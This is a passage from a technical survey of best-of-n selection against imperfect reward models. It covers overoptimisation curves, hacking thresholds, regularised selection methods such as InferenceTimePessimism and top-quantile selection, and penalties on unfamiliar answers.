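Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of these curves. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained critics of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. Then they ran best-of-n with each critic and scored the winners with the gold judge.

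They found that a simple formula fitted the gain in average gold score over a single random answer:

gain = d · (α − β · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator. For a given critic, the constant α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and the constant β describes how quickly the critic's errors reduce the improvement. They chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

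The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where the KL is α²/(4β²) and the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the gain measured in standard deviations of the gold score, the peak is at d = 2. The KL there is 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 0.98 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
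| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

The curve is very flat near its peak, so 50 candidates give 98% of the maximum gain with about a third of the computation. Even smaller values of n can be effective in practice. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that choosing the best of only four answers significantly increased human preference for WebGPT's answers.

The flatness makes the exact peak hard to locate, but also less important. If β were 0.30 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from 147 candidates to about 43. A designer who used 147 anyway would get a gain of 0.80 instead of the maximum 0.83. When the measurements leave a wide range of plausible peaks, it makes sense to choose an n near the bottom of that range, because fewer candidates take less compute and rare flaws are less likely to appear among them.

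To fit the formula, a designer can divide each measured gain by d. The results should lie on a straight line that starts at α and falls with a slope of β. If they clearly don't, the formula is wrong for that critic, and the measured curve is a better guide.

It is also risky to use the formula to predict quality beyond the tested values of n. It worked for Gao and colleagues up to 60 times the largest n they had seen. But a flaw that affects one answer in a million would barely change a curve measured up to n = 1,000, so no formula fitted to that curve could predict the damage at larger n.

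In these experiments, the constants changed smoothly with the size of the critic, and larger critics had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although critics trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. When Gao and colleagues replaced a generator of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, selection improved the answers less, but quality peaked at almost the same KL. They tested only those two sizes, so relying on an old value of n after changing the generator would be unwise.

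Proxy scores kept rising with n, so they did not show the peak. Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted these scores well.

### When true quality has a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold for any selection method with one adjustable setting, such as n, where raising the setting increases both the average proxy score and the KL. The threshold is the setting beyond which true quality falls while the proxy score and KL keep rising.

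Finding it is easy if the curve has only one turning point, and they present a theorem to that effect. It makes three assumptions:

- For any two settings, the higher one favours high-scoring answers more, and the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two settings always increases with its score.
- A small increase in the setting changes the logarithm of an answer's probability by an amount that also increases with its score.
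- True quality is bounded.

Best-of-n satisfies the first two assumptions, and most measures of quality satisfy the third. When all three hold, the curve takes one of the four shapes described earlier, depending on how true quality changes with proxy score at the two ends of the range.

| Name used by Khalaf and colleagues | Among the lowest scores, a higher score means | Among the highest scores, a higher score means | As selection pressure rises, true quality |
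|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Better answers | Better answers | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Better answers | Worse answers | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Worse answers | Better answers | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Worse answers | Worse answers | Falls |

The table covers the full range of a continuous setting, which for best-of-n includes values of n below 1. Real systems start at n = 1, and the turning point may be lower than that. For example, if true quality rises up to the 33rd percentile of proxy scores and then falls, any selection at all can make answers worse, even though the critic belongs in the second row.

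The claim of a single turning point is also too strong. The proof relies on a classical theorem about how often an average can change sign. That theorem applies to the average of a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with n.

A simple counterexample satisfies all three assumptions. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score lies between the 30th and 50th percentiles or between the 98th and 99th. A random answer is good 21% of the time. With 6 candidates, the selected answer is good only 7% of the time. The rate climbs to 25% at 69 candidates and falls towards zero after that. A designer who tested only 1, 2, 4 and 8 candidates would conclude that the critic was harmful at any number of candidates.

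For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A designer can check this roughly by grouping the pool by proxy-score percentile, with narrower groups near the top, and plotting each group's average gold score. Testing n at closely spaced values over the whole feasible range is also worthwhile.

### Softer selection

Khalaf and colleagues also study two variants of best-of-n that give finer control over selection pressure.

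Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, favoring those with higher proxy scores. The probability of picking a candidate with score s is proportional to e^(λs). If λ is zero, every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3, for example, they are picked 9%, 24% and 67% of the time with λ = 1. With λ = 5, the top candidate is picked more than 99% of the time. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, so it helps to convert them to percentiles first.

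Best-of-Poisson chooses the highest-scoring candidate, as best-of-n does, but varies the number of candidates. For each prompt, the system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and adds one to get n. The average number of candidates is μ + 1, which doesn't have to be a whole number. The method makes the highest-scoring answers at most μ + 1 times as common as they are with a single candidate, the same limit as for best-of-n with μ + 1 candidates.

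The main attraction of Best-of-Poisson is theoretical. When proxy scores are percentiles, it reaches a given average score with a KL from the generator within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible. Sampling directly from the distribution that achieves the minimum is impractical for a language model. This efficiency doesn't make the critic more accurate, and Khalaf and colleagues found that true quality under Best-of-Poisson also rose and then fell.

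### HedgeTune

HedgeTune is their algorithm for finding the hacking threshold of any of the three methods. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect a set of answers with both proxy scores and true scores.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1.
3. For a trial value of n, estimate how true quality would change if n increased slightly.
4. Adjust n with a standard root-finding method until that change is zero.
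5. Round the result to the nearest whole number.

Best-of-n selects answers at percentile u with density n · u^(n−1), as in the earlier formula for w(u). Differentiating the average true quality with respect to n gives the condition that HedgeTune solves:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u from 0 to 1

where r(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u. The factor in brackets is positive only when u is greater than e^(−1/n). For n = 10, that is about the 90th percentile. Adding a candidate at that point makes answers above the 90th percentile more common and those below it rarer. At the threshold, the change in quality from these two effects cancels out.

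Khalaf and colleagues check the method on a case with an exact solution. True quality is proportional to u¹² · (1 − u), where u is the answer's percentile written as a fraction. It peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average quality of the answer selected from n candidates is then proportional to n / ((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13. If the best possible answer has a quality of 1, the average is 0.19 for a random answer, 0.68 for 12 or 13 candidates and 0.27 for 100. HedgeTune found the correct threshold.

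For soft best-of-n, n stays fixed and the algorithm looks for the best λ. It simulates many sets of n percentiles and calculates the covariance between true quality and percentile in each, weighting each candidate by its chance of winning. When the average covariance is zero, a slightly higher λ would neither help nor hurt. The single-peak theorem does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues report that simple estimators were numerically unstable for it.

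For ordinary best-of-n, HedgeTune adds little to the gold-judge test. It needs the same data, and a designer who has estimated quality at every n can already see which n is best. Its root-finder can also stop at the wrong place. In the counterexample with two good ranges, the slope is zero near n = 6 as well as near n = 69, so HedgeTune could return almost the worst possible value of n. It is more useful for continuous settings such as λ and μ.

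All of these methods need some true scores. Khalaf and colleagues describe collecting them as a one-time calibration, and suggest getting them from a language model judge or from a reward model that is too expensive to run in production. The calibration is valid only while the prompts, generator and critic stay much the same.

### How well tuning works

In the experiment with the Reddit post, Khalaf and colleagues measured how often the selected summary's true score was at least 10% higher than a random summary's. When the flaw covered only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ improved on ordinary best-of-n by about 10%, starting at around n = 50. This comparison uses the same n for both methods, at a value where ordinary best-of-n has already started to get worse.

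Their second experiment used critics with naturally occurring errors. A generator with 1.4 billion parameters produced 12,600 answers to each prompt. The gold judge was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained critics with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of the judge's comparisons and repeated every run with four random seeds. In half the conditions, they added 25% random noise to the labels.

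Overoptimisation was more pronounced with noisy labels and more apparent with less training data. Some critics lowered true quality from the start, so the best choice was not to use them. For a few others, quality fell or stayed flat over a wide range of n and then rose. These critics differed even though they all had the same architecture and learned from the same judge. A developer who retrains a critic should repeat the test, because the old n may no longer suit it.

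With a tuned λ, soft best-of-n reached the same peak quality as ordinary best-of-n and stayed close to that peak as n grew. It is therefore a useful safeguard for a system that has to draw many candidates. A designer who is free to choose n can get about the same quality with less compute by using ordinary best-of-n with fewer candidates.

### How much selection the training data supports

A critic trained on more comparisons should tolerate more selection. Gao and colleagues found this too, but no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They find that the largest attainable gain in true quality grows roughly like

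√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons in the critic's training data and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest allowed KL divergence from the generator.

They derive this from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. They prove that no way of using the comparisons can achieve a gain larger than

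σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Two separate limits produce this bound. The KL budget alone limits how far the average of a normal distribution can rise, which caps the gain at σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data don't distinguish the remaining answers from one another. At best, one can therefore find the best of about 2pM answers, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number.

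Suppose σ is 1 and p is 0.01. The data then limit the gain to 3.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 3.9 with 100,000, so ten times as much data raises the limit by only about 20%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget K in proportion to log(pM). Slower growth leaves some of the possible gain unused, and faster growth risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so adding 2.3 nats to K means using ten times as many candidates. Their upper bound would justify that increase for ten times as much data. They also construct a strategy that comes close to the bound with only half that increase in K, or about three times as many candidates. As a rough guide, a critic with ten times as much training data might support between three and ten times as many candidates. This range doesn't give a starting number, so a designer still needs to find the peak for at least one critic.

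The theory also doesn't explain why true quality falls. The critic in the proof scores each answer by its expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising more strongly against such a critic never lowers average quality, although it eventually stops helping. Real reward models don't reliably score answers this way, and optimising against them beyond the point where true quality peaks can lower it.

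To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000, with the largest built from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of answers each. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, tried values of n up to 8,192 with the *WebGPT* estimator, and recorded the peak gold score for each critic.

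For the smallest critics, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain across ten training-set sizes, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The result was similar for larger critics. It also held when a method that approximates reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n, and when added noise changed a third of the labels, though the fits were then somewhat looser.

These results leave little doubt that returns diminish quickly as the training data grow, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest critics, a log M curve fitted almost as well as √(log M), at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for both larger sizes.

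Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to other systems. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts, and collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. At the largest n, the pool was no bigger than n, so each estimate depended on a single answer per prompt.

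### Recent verifiers at 32, 64 and 128 candidates

Newer critics still differ greatly in how they respond to selection. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 of them on maths problems. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote 128 solutions to each problem, and every critic scored the same solutions. The gold judge was essentially an answer key.

The table shows seven of the critics on the benchmarks MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GSM8K, a set of easier grade-school problems. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step. The first row is an estimate based on a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the same model revised its solutions.

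| Critic | Type | MATH500 accuracy at n = 32, 64, 128 | GSM8K accuracy at n = 32, 64, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution) | – | about 47% | about 81% |
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B | Reasoning model with tools | 73.8%, 76.2%, 79.0% | 93.0%, 92.6%, 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 65.2%, 69.4%, 70.2% | 94.5%, 94.7%, 95.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-PRM | Process reward model | 66.6%, 66.6%, 66.6% | 90.0%, 89.2%, 89.6% |
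| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Outcome reward model | 54.6%, 56.4%, 55.4% | 91.2%, 90.8%, 91.5% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Outcome reward model | 45.6%, 48.8%, 46.6% | 77.9%, 75.5%, 73.4% |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Process reward model | 38.8%, 36.0%, 33.8% | 70.0%, 66.3%, 62.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Process reward model | 36.0%, 31.8%, 31.0% | 66.0%, 62.1%, 57.5% |

Selecting solutions with either EurusPRM critic gave lower accuracy than choosing at random, and accuracy fell further with more candidates. Since accuracy was already below the random level at n = 32, any peak must have come earlier. Several other critics gained little or nothing from extra candidates. Zhang and colleagues' critic kept improving on MATH500 up to the largest n they tested.

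Neither the type nor the size of a critic predicted how its results changed as candidates were added. Among the process reward models, one improved on MATH500, one stayed flat and two declined. The 70-billion-parameter outcome model gained almost nothing from extra candidates, while the best critic on MATH500 had only 4 billion parameters.

The results also depended on the task. Math-Shepherd was flat on MATH500 but fell from 43.1% to 39.3% on Gaokao2023, a set of questions from Chinese university entrance exams. A public benchmark is enough to rule out a bad critic, but not to choose the number of candidates for a different kind of question.

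Small differences in these results may be noise. The comparison also included AIME24, a set of 30 harder competition problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 points of accuracy. EurusPRM-Stage2 appeared to improve accuracy there from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two correct answers.

Even a critic that keeps improving may not justify a large number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues' critic checks each solution forwards from the problem and backwards from the answer, and can run Python code. A check averages about 8,300 tokens, compared with about 2,600 for a single pass by the model it was built on. Checking 32 solutions therefore takes about 270,000 tokens per problem, and checking 128 takes more than a million. The extra checks raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on MATH500 and by 0.3 on GSM8K.

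## Limiting how far the selected answers can drift from the generator

Drawing more candidates in best-of-n raises the chance that one of them is good, but it also raises the chance that one of the critic's rarest mistakes determines which answer is selected. A test against a gold judge can find the n that works best on average, but the best n may differ from prompt to prompt, and nobody can run such a test on every prompt a user sends.

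Several newer methods control drift separately from the number of candidates. The designer sets a limit on how much more common selection can make any answer than it is under the generator. Extra candidates then use more computation but don't keep moving the output further from the generator.

### Coverage and a limit on every method

Selection can only return answers that the generator produces, so its success depends on how often the generator produces good ones. Huang and colleagues measure this against a comparator, an imagined generator that gives good answers more often than the real one. Their coverage coefficient is

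C = E_comparator[ P_comparator(answer) / P_generator(answer) ]

C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the real generator, averaged over the comparator's answers. A larger C means worse coverage. If 5% of the generator's answers are correct and the comparator picks at random among the correct ones, each correct answer is 20 times as likely under the comparator as under the generator, so C is 20.

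The regret of a selection method is the comparator's average true quality minus the method's own. Let e² again be the critic's mean squared error on the generator's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that for any C of at least 16, and any method that relies only on the generator and the critic's scores, there is a case where the regret is at least

¼ · √(C · e²)

With C = 20 and e = 0.05, that is 0.056 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. More computation can't reduce it, because you can't tell from the samples and scores which scores are wrong.

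### How close best-of-n comes to the limit

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret. If scores run from 0 to 1, the bound is, up to a constant factor,

C · log(1/e²) / n + √(n · e²)

The part that falls with n reflects the risk that no candidate is as good as the comparator's answers. The part that rises with n is the square-root error bound from earlier. The bound applies once n is at least about C · log(1/e²).

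If we ignore logarithms, the two parts balance when n is about (C/e)^(2/3), and the regret is then about (C · e²)^(1/3). This is worse than the limit for the best possible method. For example, if C is small and e is 0.001, best-of-n can have a regret of about 0.01, while the limit is about 0.001.

A better proof couldn't close this gap, because Huang and colleagues construct cases with good coverage in which the regret of best-of-n grows like √(n · e²), up to logarithms. They also show that for every n there is a case where the regret is at least about e^(2/3), because a large n exposes the system to the critic's errors and a small n provides too little information to compete with the comparator.

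Best-of-n has much lower regret when no answer is far more likely under the comparator than under the generator. Let C_max be the largest ratio of the comparator's probability to the generator's, and let C be the average ratio. With n around C_max · log(1/e), the regret of best-of-n is at most about √(C_max · e²), again ignoring logarithms. This matches the limit when C_max equals C.

C and C_max are equal for questions with right and wrong answers if the comparator picks at random among the correct ones. They can differ greatly when answers are graded by quality. Suppose a comparator takes 99.99% of its answers from a group it picks 10 times as often as the generator does, and the other 0.01% from a group it picks 1,000 times as often. C is then about 10, but C_max is 1,000.

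### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism to reach the limit in both situations. Its main setting, β, controls how cautious it is. If scores run from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the generator and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ for which the average of max(score − λ, 0) / β over these answers is exactly 1. This cutoff is the normalising constant.
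3. Give each answer the weight w = max(score − λ, 0) / β. Answers below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.
4. Draw up to N answers again, and accept each with probability w/M, where M = (1 − λ)/β is the largest weight any answer could have. Return the first one accepted.

If step 4 accepts nothing, the algorithm returns one more random answer. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same answers for both batches and fell back on best-of-n when none passed.

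Suppose five candidates have scores of 0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90, and β is 0.1. The weights must average 1, so the amounts by which scores exceed the cutoff must add up to 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If all five candidates counted, the cutoff would be 0.52, but two of them score less than that. Leaving out the lowest gives 0.575, which is still above 0.50. Leaving out the lowest two gives (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.90 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.6, which excludes exactly those two. The largest possible weight, M, is then 4.

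| Score | Amount above the cutoff | Weight | Chance of acceptance when drawn | Share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 75% | 60% |

The values in the last column apply if the system keeps drawing from these five until it accepts one. Best-of-5 would return the top candidate every time. InferenceTimePessimism would do the same at β = 0.02, but at β = 0.5 it would return that candidate only 31% of the time.

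The algorithm can't detect whether the 0.90 is a mistake; it can only limit the damage if it is. The cutoff is never lower than the average score minus β, so the ideal version of the algorithm makes no answer more than 1 + 1/β times as common as it is in the generator's output. With β = 0.1, the limit is 11 times, however many candidates the system draws.

Once N is large enough, the regret is at most about

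√(C · e²) + β · C + e²/β

A large β keeps the algorithm too close to the generator to find the good answers, while a small one exposes it to the critic's errors. Setting β to e/√C makes all three parts equal, and the regret then matches the limit for any method up to a constant factor. This requires about √C/e candidates, ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least about 1/e candidates to reach the limit in general.

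Calling the algorithm scaling-monotonic is slightly misleading, because quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guarantee, although it can't fall below it. Designers also rarely know C or e, so they still have to tune β against a gold judge, much as HedgeTune tunes n.

### Why chi-squared works where KL can fail

The weights in step 3 are the exact solution to an optimisation problem. They maximise the average proxy score minus β times the chi-squared divergence from the generator, which is

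D = ½ · (E[w²] − 1)

Here w is the ratio by which selection changes an answer's frequency, and E is the average over the generator's answers. E[w²] also appears in the earlier bound on error after selection, √(E[w²] · e²). Penalising chi-squared divergence therefore penalises the quantity that determines how much worse the critic's errors can get.

KL divergence averages log w instead, so it can stay small while a few answers become far more common, as in the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores. This happens, for example, if selection raises a group of answers from one in a million to 1% of the output and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged.

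| Shift from the generator | KL (nats) | E[w²] | Bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 2.9 · e |
| One in a million raised to 1% | 0.08 | 101 | 10 · e |

Best-of-16 has 22 times the KL of the other shift. But if the critic overrates that one-in-a-million group by a full point and scores everything else correctly, e is 0.001 and the expected error after the other shift is 0.01, ten times e.

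The argument comes from earlier work on training by some of the same researchers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that KL divergence is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence, while chi-squared can be far larger than KL. The paper changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to train a generator on comparisons without a separate reward model, to add a chi-squared penalty. The resulting guarantee depends on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas methods without this kind of pessimism generally need data that cover every policy the training might consider.

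At run time, selection with a KL penalty gives each answer a weight proportional to e^(score/β). Huang and colleagues note that in some cases no β lets this rule match their guarantee. With β = 0.1, rejection sampling may also need about e^10, or 22,000, draws in the worst case, compared with about 11 for the chi-squared version. These are worst cases, though, and a KL penalty may work well with a particular critic.

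### Results on GSM8K

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single random answer. It covers the weakest of their four critics, OASST, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest, ARMO-RM, which is several times bigger.

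| Generator | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-8,192 | ARMO-RM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the weak critic, best-of-n at this size did worse than no selection for all four generators, while InferenceTimePessimism did slightly better than no selection. InferenceTimePessimism did worse than best-of-n when the critic was strong, and the gap was largest for Mistral-7B. On one problem that Huang and colleagues examined closely, ARMO-RM scored the best correct answer above every incorrect one, so more candidates could only help.

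The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because it uses the best β for each case but fixes best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. When Huang and colleagues also tuned n, the two methods performed about equally well. They attribute this to the task, since theory predicts that tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong. InferenceTimePessimism was still more robust, in that its accuracy held up better as N grew over a range of β values, although avoiding overoptimisation entirely usually required some tuning.

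The theory predicts a larger advantage when quality is graded, but there is little evidence on that. The paper's only open-ended test used 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results were too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

### The case that best-of-n is already optimal

In a newer paper, Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They don't dispute the theorems in the paper that introduced InferenceTimePessimism, which Block also co-wrote, but they argue that those theorems measure the wrong things.

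Expected true quality makes sense only if each answer has a meaningful numerical value, but for open-ended answers, developers usually have only comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected answer beats a random one from the generator, with ties counting as half. They measure the critic's error by how often it misorders two random answers. Neither this error nor the answer that best-of-n selects depends on the scale of the scores.

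They also replace the coverage coefficient with a measure of excess mass. For a given M, each answer's limit is M times its probability under the generator, and the excess mass is the total part of the comparator's probability that lies above these limits. If 5% of the generator's answers are correct and the comparator picks at random among them, the excess mass is zero for any M of 20 or more.

Let ε be the pairwise error. Sriraman and Block prove that the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the comparator's by at most about

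n · ε · log(1/ε) + excess mass at M = n / log(1/ε)

Here too, one part rises with n and the other falls. Every method provably has cases where the shortfall is at least about the smallest value, over all M, of M · ε plus the excess mass at M. Tuned best-of-n reaches that value up to a logarithm, and in general no method can reach it with many fewer samples.

The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because expected quality and win rate treat rare, extremely good answers differently. In the hard cases for expected quality, a few answers are so good that missing them lowers the expectation substantially. Under win rate, an answer can do no better than beat its opponent, so missing a few exceptional ones matters little.

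Neither pairwise error nor squared error is the stricter measure of a critic in every case. Multiplying a perfect critic's scores by 100 leaves its pairwise error at zero but makes its squared error large. If 90% of answers are almost equally good, a little noise in the scores can reverse the order of many pairs while the squared error stays close to zero. Sriraman and Block construct such a case where the pairwise error is at least 20%. They also show that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about expected quality if rewards have no upper limit.

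### Choosing at random from the top scores

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. Their remedy, which is simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, is to draw N candidates, keep the N/M highest-scoring ones (rounded up), and return one of those at random. With M = 20, the system would choose among the top 5 of 100 candidates or the top 50 of 1,000.

This top-quantile selection makes no answer more than M times as common, however large N is. It approximates the exact solution to a problem that maximises proxy score with a penalty on excess mass. Its win rate falls short of the comparator's by at most about

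excess mass at M + M · ε + 1/N

Only the last part depends on N, and it shrinks as N grows.

Extra candidates raise the selected answer's rank under the critic. With M = 20 and a large N, the critic ranks the selected answer above a random one 97.5% of the time. Best-of-20, which has the same limit on how common an answer can become, reaches 95.2%, and best-of-n needs 39 candidates to reach 97.5%.

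The one-in-a-thousand critic from earlier illustrates the difference in true quality. The table uses near-best settings for each method, which a designer could choose only by knowing about the flaw or testing for it.

| Method | Bad answers returned | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| Best-of-n as n grows without limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.003, very large N | 2.6% | 0.95 |
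| Top-quantile selection, M = 22, very large N | 2.2% | 0.96 |

Both regularised methods beat tuned best-of-n only slightly. Their advantage is that a designer who draws far too many candidates loses almost nothing.

The comparison can also be against a stronger model's answers, as in many chatbot benchmarks. The guarantee then weakens in proportion to L, the largest ratio, over all answers, of the stronger model's probability of giving an answer to the generator's. The part that depends on N also shrinks more slowly, like √(M/N).

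Sriraman and Block's paper is entirely theoretical and doesn't test top-quantile selection with a real critic. M needs tuning, as n does, and they expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever designers don't need protection at large N.

### When the chi-squared method does badly

Sriraman and Block also prove that the win-rate shortfall of InferenceTimePessimism's ideal distribution can be any number of times larger than top-quantile selection's, even with the best possible β. Their proof uses a construction with three kinds of answer, and the numbers here are one instance of that construction.

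| Kind of answer | Share of the generator's answers | True rank | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 9.9% | Best | 0.1 |
| Mediocre | 90% | Middle | 0 |
| Bad | 0.1% | Worst | 1 |

The critic orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Top-quantile selection with M = 10 picks at random from the excellent and bad answers, and returns a bad one 1% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism weights answers by how far their scores exceed the cutoff. With the best β, the cutoff is zero and a bad answer gets ten times the weight of an excellent one, so 9.2% of the returned answers are bad. Always returning an excellent answer would give a win rate of 95%. Top-quantile selection reaches 94%, best-of-n with the best n (38) reaches 91%, and InferenceTimePessimism reaches 86%.

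This is consistent with the guarantee from Huang and colleagues. If the true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the critic's mean squared error is about 0.31, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. If they are 0.1, just above 0, and 0, the mean squared error is only 0.001, but returning a bad answer 9.2% of the time lowers average quality by less than 0.01. Win rate is the same in both cases because the order of the answers is the same.

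The result in this example depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Converting the scores to percentiles before applying InferenceTimePessimism would cut the share of bad answers to about 1.1%. This is a sensible precaution with reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no natural scale, but the original guarantee would then apply to error measured in percentiles.

### Which method fits which task

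For questions with right and wrong answers, the dispute matters little in practice. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds half a point of win rate, so the two measures of success agree, and tuned best-of-n is close to optimal under both theories. It is the default choice if a designer has an answer key for tuning n. A regularised method is more useful when the system must draw many candidates anyway, or when the best n varies so much between prompts that no single value is safe.

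Many solutions to a maths problem end in the same answer, so answers can also be filtered by how often they appear. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, first discard answers that appear too rarely among the N samples, then pick those with the highest scores. If an answer must make up 5% of the samples, a wrong answer that appears once in 1,000 can't be selected, however high its score. They prove that quality doesn't degrade as N grows, provided the task has a single best answer. In contrast, majority voting can fail even with a perfect critic and unlimited samples, since a wrong answer may be more common than the right one. In their experiments on maths problems, Best-of-Majority outperformed both majority voting and best-of-n. However, it discards correct answers that the generator rarely finds.

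For open-ended answers, the choice of selection method depends on how much the severity of failures varies. If the aim is to select answers people prefer, win rate is the better measure, and the theory supports tuned best-of-n or, for large N, top-quantile selection. But win rate treats a dangerous answer the same as a slightly clumsy one if both lose the comparison. When some failures are much worse than others, expected quality is more appropriate. InferenceTimePessimism then has the stronger guarantee if the critic's scores reflect the size of those differences, but few reward models trained only on comparisons can be relied on to produce such scores.

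All these limits are relative to the current generator, so they offer little protection if the critic is already wrong about the generator's ordinary answers. The chi-squared and top-quantile methods also treat two answers with the same score identically, even if only one resembles the critic's training data. Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar.

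## Lowering the scores of proposals the critic does not recognise

Suppose two answers both score 0.9, but only one of them resembles anything in the critic's training data. A designer who can measure that difference can subtract a penalty from the unfamiliar answer's score and then run best-of-n as usual:

adjusted score = proxy score − λ · unfamiliarity

The weight λ sets how much the system lowers a proposal's score for being unfamiliar to the critic. Measuring unfamiliarity is the hard part. One approach uses the prediction error of a small extra network, and another uses disagreement among several critics.

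### Caution

Yu and colleagues call their method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique from reinforcement learning. Curiosity rewards an agent for reaching situations where a small network makes bad predictions, since such a network usually predicts well only on data like its training data. Caution treats the same error as a reason for distrust. It works as follows:

1. Draw answers from the generator to a set of training prompts. Nobody has to label them.
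2. Run the reward model on each answer and record its internal features T, which are the output of its tenth layer.
3. Train a small network P to predict those features from the prompt and the answer.
4. At run time, measure the prediction error for each of the N candidates and return the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

For a prompt x and an answer y, the adjusted score is

score(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

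Raw scores and errors are on different scales, so Yu and colleagues first rescale both to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a separate set of answers.

The method takes little compute. The predictor trained on at most 5,000 answers and needed a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. The reward model already computes T when it scores a candidate, so the main extra computation at run time is one pass through P per candidate, which takes compute of the same order as scoring. But the designer needs access to the reward model's internal features, so the method can't be used with a critic that is only available through an API.

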